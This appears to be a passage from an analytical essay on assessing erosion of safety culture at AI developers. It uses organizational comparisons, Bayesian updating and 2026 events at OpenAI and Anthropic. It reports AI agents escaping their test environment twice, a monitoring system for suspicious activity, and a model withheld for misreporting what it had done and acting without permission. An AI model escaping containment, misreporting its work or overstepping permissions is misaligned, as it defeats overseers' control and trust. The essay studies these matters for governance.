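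Diane Vaughan, who coined "normalization of deviance", has also written about how to compare one organization with another. In *Theorizing Disaster* (2004), she describes starting her study of Challenger with an analogy to corporate crime. The analogy helped her decide where to look, but she learned most from where it failed. It had seemed to fit because the official account suggested that managers under schedule pressure had broken safety rules. From the archives, she learned that NASA's rules allowed the waivers she had taken for violations, and that managers had followed the procedure for granting them.

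Vaughan compares how organizations work, including who sees which information and how decisions are passed up the hierarchy, and looks as hard for differences as for similarities. She also compares cases with different outcomes. In a 2005 essay, she compared NASA with air traffic control, where controllers learn to notice small departures from the plan and correct them at once.

OpenAI's merger of safety and research resembles the combined roles at Johnson Space Center that the Columbia board criticized. But Naval Reactors also made safety part of everyone's job, and its record was excellent. By her method, combined roles can't explain the difference, because they appear in both the failure and the success. A better explanation may be the Naval Reactors rule that all the affected technical managers must agree. A director at OpenAI should therefore ask whether a launch can proceed without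 the agreement of the people who tested the model.

### How far one event should move an opinion

Someone following the news about an AI developer is usually trying to judge whether its safety work is eroding. (Whether a disaster will follow is a separate and much harder question.) Bayes' rule says how much a single event should change the answer:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the event if safety is eroding ÷ chance of the event if it is not)

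Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 30 percent probability means odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

All the probabilities in these two examples are invented. In the first, a company has a 0.6 chance of reorganizing its safety staff in a given year if safety is eroding, and a 0.4 chance if it is not. Someone who starts with a 30 percent estimate that safety is eroding, or odds of 0.43, moves to odds of 0.43 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.64, or 39 percent, after a reorganization. In the second, the company has a 0.3 chance of releasing a model over a written objection from its own safety team if safety is eroding, and a 0.03 chance if it is not. Starting again from 30 percent, the same person moves to odds of 0.43 × 0.3/0.03 = 4.3, or 81 percent, after such a release.

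| Opinion beforehand | After a reorganization | After a release over a written objection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 53% |
| 30% | 39% | 81% |
| 50% | 60% | 91% |

A reorganization moves the estimate little because it is the more common event in both kinds of company. In the example, most eroding companies never release a model over a written objection, but healthy companies hardly ever do, so such a release moves the estimate more. Two directors who agree about every event can still disagree about the company because one of them trusted it less to begin with, and their argument will be more useful if they say so.

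Readers can easily count one event several times. If a company reorganizes, a safety leader resigns because of it, and a newspaper describes part of the same reorganization a month later, a reader who multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each story will arrive at 59 percent. All three stories concern one decision, so 39 percent is closer. Under the formula, a later event should change the odds again only to the extent that the earlier one did not already make it likely.

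### OpenAI's record

OpenAI reorganizes its safety work so often that another reorganization is weak evidence. Gizmodo compared leading safety there to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional band that keeps losing drummers. It listed the departures of Jan Leike in May 2024 and, later, Miles Brundage, who led work on readiness for AGI, and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health. It also listed the closing of the mission alignment team in February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes that team's job as promoting the company's stated mission, although Gizmodo took it for a successor to the superalignment team. Platformer also reports that the team's seven employees moved to other teams.

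Comparing safety with other departments at OpenAI avoids relying on the company's own past, which is no guide to what a healthy company does if its safety work has been eroding since 2024. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer among the August departures, along with the heads of safety and ethics. Axios attributes the changes mostly to strategy before the company's planned share listing. Since OpenAI was also replacing its sales chief that month, it would probably have moved some safety managers anyway.

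#### July and August

On July 10, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke was leaving after two years as OpenAI's head of safety systems. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan notes that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

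The merger did not cause the attack on Hugging Face, which had its origins in May and began the day after Wired's story. At NASA, by contrast, the cuts came years before the accident. Finding out whether weak checks contributed to the attack would mean looking at how OpenAI organized its safety work in the spring, which the public knows much less about.

In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, dates the change to the end of July and adds that nobody appeared to have lost a job. When OpenAI denied the report, The Next Web printed the denial and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for repeating the original account and said that, as it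 understood, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led preparedness. OpenAI's statement did not name a successor. Most of this looks like a continuation of the July reorganization, so it should add little to an estimate that already includes July.

In the same week, however, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources toward safety. OpenAI confirmed the slowdown that day in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity.

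OpenAI did pause, but only some of its training. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the company stopped for two weeks the reinforcement learning of its newest models meant for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Some of that work had resumed by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run was still on hold. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would delay later ones. Fortune reported that OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on August 28, which suggests that the slowdown was short for at least some kinds of training.

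OpenAI also described a new monitoring system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimated that the system would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, which is a real expense. The system would shorten the two and a half hours that Robinson described if somebody acts on the alert.

The pause should count for more if OpenAI gave up more to make it. Yicai relayed reports that OpenAI's revenue had grown to $6.7 billion in the second quarter while its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion, and that some investors wanted it to catch up with Anthropic. A company in that position loses a good deal from two idle weeks. Skeptics quoted by Yicai replied that a safety pause would also be a convenient explanation for a training run that was going badly and, correctly, that outsiders could not tell the difference. A director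 could settle it by checking how the run was performing on the day it stopped.

#### The canceled launch

The August repairs were not enough. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported on September 26 that agents had left their test environment again the previous weekend and that OpenAI had stopped training again to improve its security. The second pause is evidence that people at OpenAI took the failure seriously, whereas NASA kept flying after the foam strike on Atlantis.

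Two days later, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been aiming to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported the company's confirmation. The fullest account is the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks alone, but Jain said it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more prone to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

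Researchers raised concerns during testing and the company cancelled a launch that was days or weeks away, which is almost the opposite of a release over a written objection. If a company cancels such a launch with probability 0.2 when safety is eroding and 0.4 when it is not (invented figures again), the cancellation halves the odds that safety is eroding and brings the probability back down from 39 percent to 24. It is also the best evidence that Jain's team can still be heard after the merger.

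The decision to hold the model back would be stronger evidence of the safety team's influence if safety and sales had clearly conflicted. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work, so a manager who cared only about revenue might have held the model back too. A better test would be a model that customers would love but that mainly endangers other people.

#### Three dismissals and a resignation

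On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. Robinson's essay announcing his resignation appeared two days after the report.

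The three published a four-page letter on October 8, and they describe different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He answered, "Talking to METR was my job." Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes Wang as saying the stated reason was access to an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked for its removal, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. Balesni had been working on keeping advanced models possible to monitor. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes him as saying he believes the three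 lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there was a pattern of misconduct beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. The company did not say which policies the three had broken. An internal memo praised their work and agreed with their requests, including one to keep outside auditors inside the company.

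The dismissals could be strong evidence or almost none, depending on the reasons for them. If the three shared material that any employee would be fired for sharing, a healthy company would have fired them too, and an estimate of 30 percent should stay at 30. If OpenAI fired Korbak for giving investigators what they needed, that might be as strong a sign as a release over a written objection, which raised the same estimate to 81 percent. CNBC found that all three had posted in September about safety or about slowing down frontier development. That looks suspicious, but how much it should count depends on how many of their colleagues posted similar things and kept their jobs.

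It was also the second disputed dismissal of the year. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* relays a Wall Street Journal report from February that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Two cases are harder to dismiss as chance than one, though the company's account of each may be accurate.

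The dismissals can silence people even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. According to the letter, former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that were normal a week earlier. Staff who don't know which rule the three broke can't tell how to avoid breaking it, and the cautious ones will talk to outside evaluators less. California's new law gives them limited protection, because it covers warnings to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not warnings to METR.

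### Anthropic's record

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on February 9 in a public letter. He wrote that the world was "in peril" from several connected crises, including AI, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not describe a skipped test or an overruled objection. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards.

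Fifteen days later, the new version of Anthropic's safety framework took effect without the old pledge to pause. No public evidence shows that the two events are connected, despite the close timing. The policy change is much better evidence about Anthropic than Sharma's letter, because anyone can compare the old and new versions, while the letter could describe the strain of working at almost any ambitious company.

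The researcher Jacob Coxon also resigned from Anthropic in September. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, but judged current models to be low-risk.

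Hubinger and Coxon therefore seem to disagree more about what a worried person should do than about the danger. Anthropic's position since February has been that if one careful company stops alone, the careless ones set the pace. Someone who accepts this can believe in a 10 percent risk and keep working there, while someone who thinks Anthropic's presence speeds up the race will leave. Neither choice is much evidence of whether the company's safety teams have lost money, information or authority.

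Resignations are also weak evidence because researchers leave large companies every month, and the public hears mostly from the unhappy ones who are willing to speak. A resignation is more informative when it includes details that someone else could check. Robinson's essay includes one such detail, an alarm that did not stop a training run, so it deserves more weight than Sharma's letter, whatever one thinks of the nuclear comparison.

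### The seven lessons applied

The marks below rest on public evidence up to early December 2026.

| Lesson | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Not met | Unknown |
| Authority to stop work | Unknown | Unknown |
| Control of resources | Unknown | Unknown |
| Burden of proof | Met in August for cybersecurity; unknown otherwise | Not met in August for automated research |
| Normalization of deviance | Not met in June and July; unknown since | Met for the break-ins |
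| Misleading measures | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pressure on dissenters | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI fails on the reporting line because the executive above its safety teams is also responsible for research. Anthropic gets credit for requiring board approval to change its thresholds, but the public does not know whom its testers report to.

The marks for burden of proof, which each cover only one decision, may surprise readers who think of Anthropic as the more careful company. OpenAI slowed down on preliminary evidence that Astra might have crossed a threshold. Anthropic's private estimate in August was already close to its threshold for automated research, but it did not treat the threshold as met until November.

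The ranking reverses on normalization of deviance, where Anthropic did better than OpenAI. In July, OpenAI repaired its crashed system and resumed testing without understanding what the agents had been doing. Anthropic reran its break-ins and replaced its reassuring explanation with a more troubling one. OpenAI has behaved better since then, but nobody outside the company knows what case it made for restarting after either pause.

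OpenAI stopped work at least three times between August and the end of September, so somebody there can stop it. The mark for authority is still "unknown" because the company has not said whether the safety team could have insisted on stopping.

### Documents that would settle the unknowns

Directors could ask for all of these, and most of them should already exist.

- Reporting line: the organization charts from before and after July, with the bonus criteria for every manager between the testers and the chief executive.
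- Authority: a log of all requests to pause a run or delay a launch, including the refused ones, with the name of whoever decided and whoever allowed work to restart. The public hears only about the requests that succeeded.
- Resources: monthly computing power by team, with any transfers away from safety work.
- Burden of proof: the test plan for GPT-6.1 Astra, with pass marks and the date someone set them, and at Anthropic the drafts of the August risk report.
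- Normalization of deviance: OpenAI's written case for resuming after each pause, and Anthropic's for resuming its hacking exercises.
- Misleading measures: the safety figures in the last four sets of board papers, and the results of any staged failure meant to test them.
- Dissent: the file on the three dismissals, with the policies OpenAI relied on and its treatment of other employees who broke them. Both companies could also run an anonymous survey like the one Boeing gave its authorized representatives, and show the board the answers.

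Regulators and congressional committees can demand some of these documents. Journalists mostly can't, but they can ask whether each one exists and when it was written. A pass mark dated after the test, or a case for restarting dated after the restart, would be worth reporting even if the company kept the contents secret.
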